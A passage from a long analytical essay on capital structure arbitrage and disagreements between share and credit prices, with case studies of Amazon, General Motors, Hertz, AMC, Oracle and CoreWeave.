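The first two rows show the two ways the gap can close, and the trader doesn't need to know which price was wrong. In the third row, bad news arrives, the gap stays the same, and the hedge covers most of the loss. In the fourth, both parts of the trade lose money, which might happen after a leveraged buyout is announced. The hedge is also far too small for a sudden default, because the trader chose its size to offset small price changes.

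Yu (2006), in *How Profitable Is Capital Structure Arbitrage?*, found that individual trades were risky because a trader who had sold protection could see the premium soar, get little help from the share hedge and have to close the position at a heavy loss. Portfolios of many trades did better. According to Kapadia and Pu (2009), in *Limited Arbitrage between Equity and Credit Markets*, Yu's study and another by Duarte, Longstaff and Yu both found positive returns with high Sharpe ratios, and extreme gains larger than extreme losses. The second study compared several strategies used by bond traders and found that capital structure arbitrage was among the most profitable after allowing for risk.

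Those studies used data from before the financial crisis. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated that the group running such trades at Deutsche Bank made $900 million in 2006 and $600 million in 2007. The group lost about $1.8 billion in 2008.

### Why the trade doesn't remove the gaps

Kapadia and Pu counted how often a company's share price and CDS premium moved in ways that contradict the simple Merton model, such as both rising. Their sample covers 199 companies from 2001 to 2005. Over five trading days, about 45% of movements were contradictory, close to the 50% expected if the two prices were unrelated. Over 50 days the proportion was much lower, though their draft gives it as 21.5% in one place and 28.5% in another. The contradictory movements were often large, averaging 10.1% for shares and 52 basis points for CDS premiums.

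Rising volatility could in principle explain contradictory movements in share prices and CDS premiums, but these movements were more common when share prices rose and volatility fell. Changes in companies' book debt did not explain them either. So when a company's shares and CDS premium rise together for a week, a wider range of possible outcomes is probably not the most likely reason.

Kapadia and Pu argue instead that traders are slow to close gaps because they lack money or face high costs. Their evidence comes from differences between companies. The two markets agreed better where:

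- the company was riskier, with a lower credit rating and higher equity volatility;
- its CDS were easier to trade;
- less of its risk was specific to the company, and so hard to hedge;
- analysts disagreed more about its earnings.

Hedging is cheaper at risky companies, which may explain the first result. For the earlier company worth 200, a trader who shorts $1 million of shares needs about $24.5 million of debt to balance them at 20% asset volatility, but only $3.8 million at 60%. Brokers usually demand a separate deposit for each part of the trade, so trading on a small gap at a safe company may not earn enough to justify the money it ties up. The last result fits the idea that disagreement gives traders more opportunities, because they can sell shares to optimists and protection to pessimists.

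These characteristics explained 25% of the differences between companies over one week and 42% over 50 days. Changes in short-term interest rates, a measure of traders' borrowing costs, also helped explain when contradictions became more common. That supports the argument about money better than the drop in contradictions over longer periods does, because out-of-date quotes and random price errors could also produce that drop. They would matter less over 50 days, as more real news arrives to outweigh them.

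### Which market moves first

If one market regularly moves before the other, some gaps are only delays. Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives*, found that rises in CDS premiums sometimes predicted falls in the same company's shares. This happened only with bad news, and mainly at companies that ran into credit trouble or were likely to. The effect was stronger at companies with more bank lenders. Banks have private information about their borrowers and also trade CDS, so Acharya and Johnson suspected that some were trading on that information.

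Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson (2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* Share returns predicted changes in the value of CDS protection over the following days and weeks, but not the reverse. They attributed this partly to trading costs. At the company with 20% asset volatility, news that lowers the shares by 5% should reduce the value of the debt by only about 0.2%. If dealers' buying and selling prices for five-year protection are 10 basis points apart, a trader who buys it and later sells it loses nearly 0.5%, so someone with that news would do better to trade the shares. CDS prices also adjusted faster around prominent events such as earnings announcements, which suggests that credit investors were not always paying attention.

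The two findings can be reconciled. Most companies are safe and most news about them is minor, so share prices should usually move first. Credit prices are most likely to move first when default is a real possibility and lenders know something that shareholders don't. Pasquariello and Sandulescu likewise found more signs of informed trading in bonds as default became more likely.

Later evidence suggests that credit prices can still lead share prices at companies few people follow. Alpha Architect's *The Term Structure of Credit Spreads and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2015) describes a study of the slope of credit spreads, which is how much higher spreads are for long maturities than for short ones. A steeper slope predicted lower profits, disappointing earnings and lower share returns. The link with share returns held mainly for companies with few institutional shareholders, little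 analyst coverage and thinly traded shares. It did not look like a reward for default risk.

The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* reports that the pricing of companies' shares and debt is increasingly correlated, at a time when AI spending dominates global markets and bond trading is changing. The two markets may be growing closer, but a higher correlation does not show that the gaps between them are closing, because a constant gap does not affect correlation. If a CDS premium always stood 100 basis points above the level implied by the shares, the two would be perfectly correlated, yet the gap would never close.

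## Past companies whose shares and bonds told different stories

A gap between a company's share and bond prices can also close because the company recovers, fails or raises new money. Amazon, General Motors, Hertz and the cinema chain AMC each had share and bond prices that seemed to imply different futures for the company, and what their investors received is now known.

### Amazon in 2000 and 2001

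Amazon borrowed $1.25 billion in early 1999 by selling ten-year convertible bonds with a 4.75% coupon. Credit analysts had doubts from the start, and S&P rated the bonds CCC+, a low junk rating (S&P Global Ratings, *Amazon.com's $1.25B Subordinated Notes Rated 'CCC+'*, 1999).

In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, published a report calling Amazon's credit "extremely weak and deteriorating". He calculated that the company had raised 95 cents from investors for every dollar of revenue over the previous 13 quarters. An Amazon spokesman called the report "pure hogwash". *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000) reports that the bonds fell from 75 to 58 within a day and the shares fell 19% to $33.88.

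Amazon's bonds lost about 23%, more than its shares did. In Merton's model, that can't happen if only the value of the business falls, because shareholders then take the larger percentage loss. Investors probably also decided that the company was riskier than they had thought, or bondholders rushed to sell.

By 25 January 2001 Amazon's bonds traded at 44.48 per 100 of face value, a yield of 18%, and its shares at $19. Its roughly 360 million shares were worth nearly $7 billion in total, and it had almost $2 billion of convertible debt. In *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, Suria, Tung and Kim (2001) argued that Amazon's $1.1 billion of cash and securities made it look safer than it was, because it owed much of that money to suppliers. Working capital, which is short-term assets minus short-term debts, had fallen from $703 million to $386 million in nine months. They expected suppliers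 to tighten their terms later in 2001.

These figures are enough to calculate, as before, what the shares would be worth if the company survived. The table values the bond as an ordinary loan, with a government yield of 5% and the same chance of default each year. The last column is the $19 share price plus eight years' interest, divided by the chance of survival.

| Lenders' recovery rate | Risk-neutral chance of default by early 2009 | Average share price in early 2009 if Amazon survives |
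|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | $75 |
| 20% | 76% | $118 |
| 40% | 96% | $737 |

Suria and his co-authors thought the assets behind the bonds were worth about 20 cents on the dollar, which points to the middle row. But bondholders could convert their bonds into shares at $78.03 each. If surviving shares were going to average $118, that right would have been worth at least 8 of the bond's 44 points. Lehman valued the bond at only about 1 point more than its worth as a plain loan.

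The share and bond prices mostly agree in the top row, so lenders may have expected to recover almost nothing. If they expected to recover more, the bonds were cheap relative to the shares. The bonds were about 15% too cheap according to Lehman's own model, but Suria and colleagues warned that such a figure could be meaningless for a company in this condition.

Amazon survived, and its spokesman told the BBC that Suria had predicted the company would run out of cash by the end of 2000 and had "missed by $1.1bn". In May 2008 Amazon said it would redeem $500 million of the same bonds early, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Amazon.com Remains On Watch Positive After Subordinate Note Redemption Announced* (2008). The shares traded at about $60 in early 2009, below all three averages in the table. By 2012 Amazon could borrow for ten years at 2.5%, according to Fortune's *Just how risky is Amazon's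 debt* (2012).

Amazon's equity was worth $7 billion while its bonds traded at 44 cents on the dollar, and the best explanation is that the company's possible outcomes varied widely. Amazon paid no dividends, so it was not moving cash from lenders to shareholders. Both prices fell on the same news in June 2000, which suggests that shareholders and lenders were watching the same business. A Moody's analyst said that Amazon had raised nearly all its early money by borrowing, so its lenders had taken on "very equity-like risk".

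### General Motors in May 2005

On 4 May 2005 the investor Kirk Kerkorian offered $31 a share for up to 28 million shares in General Motors (GM), on top of the 22 million he already owned. The shares had closed at $27.77 the day before, according to a news story reposted as *Kerkorian and GM*. After the offer they rose 18% to almost $33, their largest daily gain in 40 years, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The next day Standard & Poor's cut GM's and Ford's debt to junk, and GM's shares fell back. Spreads on the two companies' bonds widened by as much as 140 basis points that day, according to Bravo's *Winds of change*.

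This was bad for capital structure arbitrage traders who owned GM's bonds and had sold its shares short. A trader who held $10 million of bonds with a duration of 7, and had shorted $2 million of shares as a hedge, would have lost $360,000 on the shares after the offer. A 140-basis-point widening in the bonds' spread would then have cost nearly $1 million, less any gain on the short position if the shares fell back.

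Many funds held a similar position through convertible arbitrage, which means buying a company's convertible bonds and shorting some of its shares. Oaktree's *A Case in Point* (2005) recalls that this strategy had seemed able to earn returns in the teens almost every year. IMD's *May 2005 Ford and GM downgrade*, a business-school case study, describes huge losses among arbitrageurs as the usual links between credit and share prices broke. Euromoney's *Hedge funds* reported rumours of losses of 10% to 15% at some credit funds, but many funds told the magazine that people were exaggerating the damage. One convertible arbitrage fund run by GLG Partners had already lost more than 10% between mid-March and the end of April, according to China Daily (2005).

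Kerkorian was buying from other shareholders, so his offer took no money out of GM. It might still have led to a transfer from lenders to shareholders. Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2005) thought that parts of GMAC, GM's finance business, could fetch $14 billion, nearly as much as all of GM's shares had been worth. If GM had sold them and paid the proceeds to shareholders, its lenders would have lost valuable assets. But spreads reportedly jumped on the day of the downgrade, a day after the offer, so the jump is weak evidence of a transfer.

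The evidence for trading pressure is better. Acharya, Schaefer and Zhang (2015), in *Liquidity Risk and Correlation Risk*, found that dealers' quotes tilted heavily towards sales as investors dumped GM's and Ford's bonds. They also studied CDS premiums, using each company's share return to estimate how much its premium should have moved and treating the remainder as something other than default risk (*Liquidity Risk and Correlation Risk*, slides, 2017). The remainders at GM and Ford began to move much more closely with those at companies in every other industry.

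Trouble at GM could have hurt its parts suppliers, but it probably wouldn't have made unrelated companies much more likely to default. The pattern would make sense if dealers were left holding bonds they didn't want and demanded higher returns for taking on any credit risk.

The lenders' fears were still reasonable. Standard & Poor's later cut GM to B, and one trader quoted in GlobalCapital's *GM Fate Looms Over Credit Players* put one-year default protection at the equivalent of 1,475 basis points. GM filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, which wiped out its shareholders. A financial crisis and a deep recession had intervened, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence of whether either price was right in May 2005.

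### Hertz in 2020 and 2021

The car rental company Hertz filed for bankruptcy on 22 May 2020, after the pandemic stopped most travel. Four days later its shares traded as low as 40 cents. By the second week of June small investors were paying $5.53 a share, although Hertz was warning that they might lose everything, according to BloombergQuint's *As Hertz Exits Bankruptcy, Reddit Crowd Pockets a Big Score*. Its unsecured bonds, whose holders would be repaid before shareholders, were trading at about 30 cents on the dollar.

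An auction to settle credit default swaps on Hertz valued the company's bonds at 26.375 cents on the dollar. ABI's *While Hertz Stock Surged, CDS Auction Valued Bonds at 26 Cents* took this as a sign that the shares would probably end up worthless.

Hertz owned about 500,000 vehicles, and a shortage of new cars pushed used-car prices up 26% between April and August 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Hertz set to soar as it leaves bankruptcy behind* (2021). Selling surplus cars paid off more debt than expected. Travel then recovered, and investors bid against each other for the company. When Hertz left bankruptcy on 30 June 2021, it paid $19 billion of debts and claims in full and returned more than $1 billion to shareholders, according to its lawyers, White & Case. Shareholders received about $8 a share in cash and new stock, plus warrants to buy more shares at $13.80 within 30 years.

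Axios' *Hertz shareholders in line for $8 recovery under bankruptcy plan* (2021) concluded that "the day traders were right". That depends on when they bought. Ignoring interest and the warrants, $1,000 would have grown to:

- $20,000 in shares bought at 40 cents;
- about $1,450 in shares bought at $5.53;
- about $3,300 in bonds bought at 30 cents.

So an investor who foresaw in June 2020 that Hertz would recover would have done better, with less risk, by buying the bonds than by buying shares and selling the whole package for $8. Shareholders who kept their warrants did better than those who sold, because a public offering in November 2021 priced Hertz's shares at $29, ABI reported.

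The shares had some value because the possible outcomes varied widely. The business turned out to be worth roughly $20 billion against claims of $19 billion, so if it had been worth about 5% less, shareholders would have received nothing. Small changes in used-car prices could decide whether they were paid. But trading by small investors better explains why the shares rose almost fourteenfold in about two weeks during the bankruptcy, since nobody could have known then about the computer chip shortage that later limited the supply of new cars. The lenders were paid in full, so no value passed from them to shareholders.

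### AMC in 2021

AMC Entertainment, the world's largest cinema chain, almost went bankrupt when the pandemic closed its theatres. In 2021 its shares became a "meme stock", one that small investors buy together, often after discussing it online. The table follows its shares and one of its bonds.

| Date | Share price | Bonds due 2026, second in line for AMC's assets | Sales of new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
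| November 2020 | – | as low as 5 | – |
| December 2020 to January 2021 | $1.91 at the January low | – | $506m |
| From 29 April 2021 | $9.94 on average in the sale | – | $428m |
| 1 June 2021 | $32.04 | close to 100 | $230.5m |
| 2 June 2021 | $62.55 | 97.50 | – |
| 3 June 2021 | $51.34 | 100.75 | $587.4m |

The buyer on 1 June was the hedge fund Mudrick Capital, which paid $27.12 a share. It resold all the shares the same day because it thought AMC was overvalued, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Mudrick sells entire AMC stake, calling shares overvalued* (2021). Mudrick also owned AMC's debt, and had already made most of a $200 million profit from that debt when the shares first surged in January, ABI reported. It could therefore profit from enthusiasm for AMC's shares without wanting to keep them itself.

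In the prospectus for the 3 June sale, AMC Entertainment (2021) attributed its recent share prices to "market and trading dynamics unrelated to our underlying business" and warned people not to buy unless they could afford to lose all or most of their money. The company then sold 11.55 million shares within hours, at an average of $50.85.

That day AMC's shares fell 18% while its bonds rose 3.25 points, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AMC takes traders on a wild ride and pockets $587 million* (2021). A transfer from shareholders to lenders could explain only a small part of the fall. Shareholders lost about $5.6 billion, while lenders would have gained only about $160 million even if all of AMC's $5 billion of debt had risen by 3.25 points. Dilution also explains little, since adding 11.55 million shares at $50.85 to the existing 502 million should have lowered the price only from $62.55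 to $62.29. Most of the fall must have been the partial collapse of a price that trading had inflated.

Some value passed to lenders, mainly from buyers of the new shares. A Macquarie analyst thought AMC was worth $6 a share. If that was right, the buyers on 3 June overpaid by about $518 million, to the benefit of lenders and existing shareholders. Debt overhang is the usual reason shareholders refuse a rescue, but it did not stop this sale because the new buyers paid for much of the rescue.

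AMC's lenders did far better than those buyers. AMC Entertainment (2025) reported that a refinancing in July 2025 let it redeem all its debt due in 2026. In October 2026 AMC still owed $3.85 billion and its shares cost $3.16, according to *AMC Rallies 5% a Week After $3.97B Refinancing Closed* (Moadel, 2026). AMC had merged every ten shares into one in 2023, so someone who bought at $62.55 and held on had lost about 99%.

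The business had recovered by then. Fuster (2026), in *AMC Theatres Breaks Revenue Record for 2nd Straight Quarter With $1.71 Billion*, reports a quarterly profit of $109.3 million, or 13 cents a share. That implies about 840 million shares and an equity value of roughly $2.7 billion, compared with $31 billion on 2 June 2021. Bond investors were right to be confident in June 2021, even though their confidence rested partly on an unjustified share price.

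### Prices that change the outcome

A share price can affect whether a company survives. To raise $500 million, a company must sell 250 million shares at $2 each, but only 10 million at $50. A high share price therefore makes cash easier to raise, which lowers the chance of default and justifies a higher price for the company's bonds. Investors who bought shares in the cinema chain AMC because they expected it to survive made its survival more likely.

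However, the company must be able to sell shares while the price is high. In January 2021, AMC asked shareholders to authorise 500 million new shares, but it withdrew the plan in April because many objected to dilution. On 2 June its equity was worth about six times its debt, but it had few shares left to sell. It raised enough to help its lenders but far too little to repay them.

Low share and bond prices can help cause a company to fail. Part of Suria's argument about Amazon was that if suppliers came to doubt the company, they would demand cash sooner and cause the shortage they feared. In June 2000 a strategist at Credit Suisse First Boston made the same point about investors, saying that Amazon would run out of money if it lost access to the markets. Amazon had some protection because it had borrowed €690 million that February, and the $1.25 billion of bonds that worried investors were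 not due until 2009. A company with the same prospects but large debts due in 2001 might have failed.

AMC's rescue makes it harder to judge the earlier price of its bonds by what happened afterwards. The bonds traded at 5 cents on the dollar in November 2020, which may have been a sensible price for a company that could raise little money. Few investors would have given much weight to the possibility that people on the internet would soon pay to rescue it.

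### Why four cases prove little about the odds

Bonds of Amazon, Hertz and AMC traded at deep discounts, but the lenders eventually got their money back. People remember these companies because they recovered, so they are weak evidence that cheap bonds are a bargain. Mondaq's *The Hertz Restructuring* notes that most shareholders of bankrupt companies lose everything. If 100 companies each had a 76% chance of default, about 24 would survive, and a writer looking for dramatic recoveries could take every example from those 24.

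A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was right. Suppose one analyst had given Amazon a 76% chance of default and another 40%, and both had seemed equally credible. Amazon's survival would raise the probability that the second analyst was right from 50% to only about 71%. If someone chose the case because Amazon survived, its survival should not change that probability at all.

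Even at Amazon's bond price, investors may have thought all along that the company would probably survive. The 76% in the earlier table is a risk-neutral probability, and adjusting it with Moody's inputs for the price of risk, used earlier to convert CDS premiums, reduces it to about 44%.

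## Oracle and CoreWeave in 2025 and 2026

Oracle and CoreWeave have borrowed heavily to build data centres for artificial intelligence, and nobody yet knows how the two companies will fare. Prices up to early December 2026 only partly support the popular claim that their shareholders were optimistic about AI while their lenders were afraid.

### Oracle's shares and credit default swaps

Oracle became known for database software and now rents out computing power. On 10 September 2025, after it reported a huge backlog of cloud contracts, its shares rose 36% in a day to $328.33, which valued the company at about $922 billion. By mid-November, the shares had lost about a third of that value. Lenders were uneasy too. According to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race*, the premium on Oracle's five-year CDS had reached 80 basis points, the highest in about two years.

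On 1 February 2026 Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half by borrowing and half by selling shares and securities linked to shares. The next day its shares fell about 3%, to roughly $160, while its bonds rose and its CDS premium fell, so lenders gained and shareholders lost. Debt overhang predicts this reaction, because money from new shareholders also protects the existing debt. Lenders may also have feared beforehand that Oracle would borrow the whole amount.

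The relief was brief. The CDS premium closed at a record 198.18 basis points on 27 March and rose slightly above that level in mid-July, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. A week before the July record, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk, and said it had repeatedly underestimated how much the company needed to spend up front. Oracle's shares were also falling, and by early July they had dropped on 18 of the previous 22 trading days.

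The premium then almost doubled. It was 356 basis points on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). On 4 December it rose another 21 basis points to a record 384.87, and the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarises a Reuters report. OpenAI, a major Oracle customer, was reported that day to have missed a revenue target by nearly 20%.

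The last column converts each premium into a risk-neutral probability with the earlier formula, assuming a 40% recovery rate.

| Date | Oracle's shares | Five-year CDS premium, basis points | Risk-neutral chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | $328.33 | – | – |
| November 2025 | about a third below the peak | 80 | 6% |
| 2 February 2026 | about $160 | fell that day | – |
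| 27 March 2026 | – | 198 | 15% |
| Mid-July 2026 | fell on most days of the past month | 198 | 15% |
| 25 November 2026 | – | 356 | 26% |
| 4 December 2026 | fell 9.4% that day | 385 | 27% |

The 9.4% fall comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). BriefTea's earlier report put it at 7.8%. Even the smaller fall is enough to explain the rise in Oracle's premium without assuming that investors expected a wider range of outcomes. With asset volatility at 40%, the earlier example company, which is worth 200 and owes 100 in five years, has a credit spread of 325 basis points, close to Oracle's premium. If its shares fell by 7.8% because the business lost value, the spread in Merton's model would widen by about 28 basis points, compared with the 21-point rise in Oracle's premium.

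### The Oracle bond at 65 cents on the dollar

In November 2025 Axios also reported that a 30-year Oracle bond was trading at 65 cents on the dollar. Oracle's CDS premium of 80 basis points implied only about a 6% chance of default within five years, even though such a low bond price can suggest that a company is close to failure.

The coupon partly explains the discount. Axios did not give the bond's coupon, but Oracle sold 30-year bonds with coupons of 3.6% and 3.95% in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were low. The next table splits the 35-point discount for each of these bonds and for a new bond with a 6% coupon. It assumes a government yield of 4.7%, about the level for long maturities at the time.

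| Coupon | Years left | Credit spread at a price of 65, percentage points | Price with no credit spread | Points lost to the low coupon | Points lost to the credit spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 25 | 1.8 | 84 | 16 | 19 |
| 3.95% | 25 | 2.2 | 89 | 11 | 24 |
| 6% | 30 | 4.9 | 121 | none | 56 |

The bottom row is implausible because it requires a credit spread about six times the CDS premium. If the bond was one of the older ones, its low coupon lowered its price by 11 to 16 points and the credit spread accounted for the rest.

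However, most of the credit part was not new. Lenders ask even sound companies for some spread, and over 25 years even a small spread lowers the price a lot. With a spread of one percentage point, the 3.6% bond would have traded at about 72. Worries about Oracle in particular therefore took perhaps 7 points off the price. That roughly matches the fall Axios reported from the bond's October peak, which was about 8%, or about 6 points.

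### CoreWeave's shares and bonds

CoreWeave is younger than Oracle and has more debt for its size. It buys Nvidia chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rents them to companies such as Meta. It owed $35.6 billion on 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

Lenders became more confident in the first half of 2026. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that Applied Digital had sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to pay for a data centre for CoreWeave, down from the 10% it paid in November 2025. CoreWeave itself sold six-year unsecured bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%.

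That confidence collapsed in October:

| Date in 2026 | Shares | Unsecured bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | about $72 | – |
| June | – | 2032 bond sold at a yield of 9.675% |
| 14 October | fell 15.5% that day | yields passed 15% |
| 16 October | down more than 25% in five trading days | a 2031 bond had briefly passed 16% |
| 20 October | – | 2032 bond at 77.5, a yield of 15.7% |
| 6 November | – | 2032 bond above 16% |
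| 24 and 25 November | $42.57 | another 2031 bond at 76.6, later yielding 18% |
| 1 December | – | 2032 bond at about 16% |
| 4 December | fell 12.2% that day | – |

The figures for 14 October come from *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026), and those for the rest of that week come from *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (EconoTimes, 2026). *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) gives the 6 November yield, citing CNBC. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the late November prices.

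At $42.57, CoreWeave's shares were 77% below their record close of $183.58. The company had more than 500 million shares, so its equity was still worth more than $21 billion. Its five-year CDS premium had reached a record 1,314 basis points.

CoreWeave's business was growing fast throughout this period. On 11 November it reported quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and raised its forecast. It also ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Two weeks later one of its bonds fell to a record low. Growth is expensive for CoreWeave, which spent $14.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, about four times its revenue for the quarter.

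### How CoreWeave borrows at 7% and at 16%

In early December, CoreWeave took out its latest loan, borrowing $4.35 billion for six years at three percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Lenders paid 98.75 cents per dollar of debt and placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). That works out to a yield of a little over 7%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at the time.

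The difference is that the loan has backing that the unsecured bonds lack. A separate legal entity took out the loan, and its lenders have a claim on the chips that CoreWeave is installing for Meta. Meta's payments should cover the loan, which CoreWeave repays in instalments.

Lenders can agree about a company's future and still charge such different rates. In a simplified example, a company owes $20 billion to secured lenders and $15 billion to unsecured ones. The example ignores interest and risk premiums. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

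| | 60% chance: business worth 22 | 40% chance: business worth 120 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loans | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Unsecured bonds | 2 | 15 | 7.2 |
| Shares | 0 | 85 | 34.0 |

The secured loans are safe, the unsecured bonds trade at 48 cents on the dollar, and the shares are worth $34 billion. If the company borrows another $2 billion from secured lenders and wastes it, those lenders still get all their money back in the bad outcome, but the unsecured lenders get nothing, so their bonds fall to 40 cents. Cheap secured loans can therefore hurt CoreWeave's unsecured lenders, unless the new chips earn enough to offset the added debt.

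Secured lenders have also become warier. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its first investment-grade loan in March at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark. The December loan cost three-quarters of a point more. But in late October the March loan still traded at about 99 cents on the dollar, while the unsecured bonds were below 80.

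### Whether shareholders and lenders disagreed

The best evidence for the popular claim comes from the spring of 2026. In *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?*, Karoui (2026), of the bond manager PIMCO, compared the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) with the wider market. By 14 May, the hyperscalers' shares had beaten the S&P 500 since the start of the quarter, while their longest bonds had recently done worse than other investment-grade bonds. These are averages of several companies relative to their markets, so they don't show that any one company's shares rose while its bonds fell.

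When prices moved sharply in the autumn, shares and bonds mostly moved together. CoreWeave's shares and bonds both slumped on 14 October, and Oracle's shares fell on 4 December while its CDS premium hit a record.

Bond investors even reacted to events in the share market. On 19 October Goldman Sachs upgraded CoreWeave's shares, arguing that investors were overestimating the company's future borrowing costs, and CoreWeave's bonds rose by several points. The next day the shares of Elice, a similar company in South Korea, fell 32% on their first day of trading, and CoreWeave's bonds fell to new lows. Burns quotes a portfolio manager who said that small overseas events like this wouldn't have mattered a few weeks earlier.

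So the share and bond prices usually moved in the same direction, but their levels consistently differed. CoreWeave's bond prices imply that default is more likely than not, yet investors still value its shares at more than $21 billion.

### CoreWeave's value if it survives

If CoreWeave survives, it would have to be worth much more than it is today for both prices to make sense. The next table applies the survival calculation to the share price of $42.57 and the CDS premium of 1,314 basis points. The last column adds five years' interest at 4.5%.

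| Lenders' recovery rate | Risk-neutral chance of default within five years | Average value of a surviving share, in today's money | The same, in late 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | $82 | $102 |
| 20% | 56% | $97 | $121 |
| 40% | 67% | $127 | $159 |

The bottom row uses the conventional recovery rate, and its result is close to the 68% that Ehsan reports from S&P Global Market Intelligence. A lower rate may suit CoreWeave better, because its secured lenders have first claim on so many of its chips. If so, default is less likely than the headlines suggest.

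None of the values in the table is absurd for a company whose shares once closed at $183.58 and whose revenue has more than doubled in a year.

The same calculation makes much less difference for Oracle. With a 27% chance of default, its shares would be worth about 38% more, on average, if investors knew it would survive.

These probabilities include a premium for risk. Adjusting them with Moody's inputs, as before, lowers CoreWeave's 67% to about 40% and Oracle's 27% to about 10%. The adjustment assumes typical exposure to the market. Both companies depend on the AI boom, so investors may want a larger premium, and the real-world chances may be even lower.

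### A wide range of outcomes

Karoui uses Merton's model to explain the spring divergence. He treats AI infrastructure as a debt-funded bet that makes the shareholders' call option more valuable and the lenders' put riskier. He expected the divergence to last until companies stopped adding so much debt. This is an investor's interpretation, which he did not test against other explanations.

CoreWeave's convertible bonds offer some support. In September 2026 the company sold $4.2 billion of them, due in 2033, with a coupon of only 2.875%. If its ordinary bonds were yielding about 10% then, the payments on the convertible were worth about 65 cents per dollar of face value, and buyers were paying roughly 35 cents for the right to exchange their bonds for shares. That right is valuable only if the share price has a good chance of rising a long way. But many buyers of convertibles are arbitrage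 funds, which may have been betting more on large swings in the share price than on CoreWeave's success.

A wider range of outcomes should help shareholders, so it can explain why CoreWeave's shares are still worth so much when its bonds are so cheap. But it can't explain why the shares fell along with the bonds. The shares lost about 40% of their value between the start of the year and late November.

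### More debt

CoreWeave raised $29 billion in debt markets in 2026 before its December loan, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt in July, more than any other non-financial company.

Borrowing hurts existing lenders even when the company spends the money well. Suppose the company worth 200, with volatility at 40%, borrows another 50 that ranks equally with its old debt and buys assets worth exactly 50. In Merton's model, its old bonds fall from 85 to 78 and its shares rise from 115 to 122. The credit spread widens from 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points without any bad news about the business or increase in its volatility.

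This probably explains a good part of the rise in both companies' spreads, which is far larger than the few basis points in the ChatGPT study. It is also consistent with the fall in Oracle's premium in February, when the company promised to raise half its money from shareholders. But more debt, like more volatility, should have lifted the shares if nothing else had changed.

Investors must therefore also have lowered their estimates of what the two businesses are worth, or demanded a higher return for owning them. They had good reasons to do either. OpenAI's reported shortfall directly threatened Oracle's income. Higher borrowing costs are themselves a threat to CoreWeave, whose average cost of debt was 7.9% at the end of September. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors worried about refinancing at "punishingly high rates". CoreWeave's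 chief executive, Michael Intrator, disagreed, telling staff in October that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company.

### Hedging and thin trading

Hedging by banks may also have pushed up CDS premiums. A bank that lends to build a data centre for Oracle depends on Oracle's rent, so it may buy CDS protection on Oracle until it can sell the loan. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that investors were buying protection against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. The purchases alone don't show whether the buyers were hedging, because people who expect a default buy the same contracts.

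If few investors trade a company's CDS, one large order can also move the premium a long way, so the premium is a poor guide to what most lenders think.

Bond yields provide a check, because a distortion confined to the CDS market would leave them alone. The terms of CoreWeave's December loan imply a benchmark rate of about 4%, and ten-year government yields had briefly passed 5.3% in October. With a risk-free rate of between 4% and 5%, the spreads compare as follows:

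| | Bond yield | Credit spread, percentage points | CDS premium, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, late November | 18% | 13 to 14 | 13.1 |
| Oracle, 4 December | 8.5% | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.8 |

The two measures agree closely at both companies, so thin CDS trading is unlikely to explain much of the rise. The agreement is weaker evidence against hedging as an explanation, because an investor who sells protection to a bank can reduce the risk by shorting the company's bonds, which lowers their price.

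### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several later events could help to show which of these causes matters most:

- **A large sale of shares.** If debt is the main problem, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds should jump when it raises money from shareholders, while its shares fall or stay still. George Schultze, who invests in distressed companies, told Burns that CoreWeave would need such money. If its bonds hardly moved, lenders would probably be more worried about the business itself.
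- **Prices of share options.** If investors see a wider range of outcomes, options on the shares should become more expensive when spreads widen, by more than the fall in the share price can explain. Options with high strike prices would be the most useful.
- **Banks selling their loans.** If hedging has raised the premiums, they should fall after banks pass large data-centre loans on to other investors, even without news about Oracle or CoreWeave.
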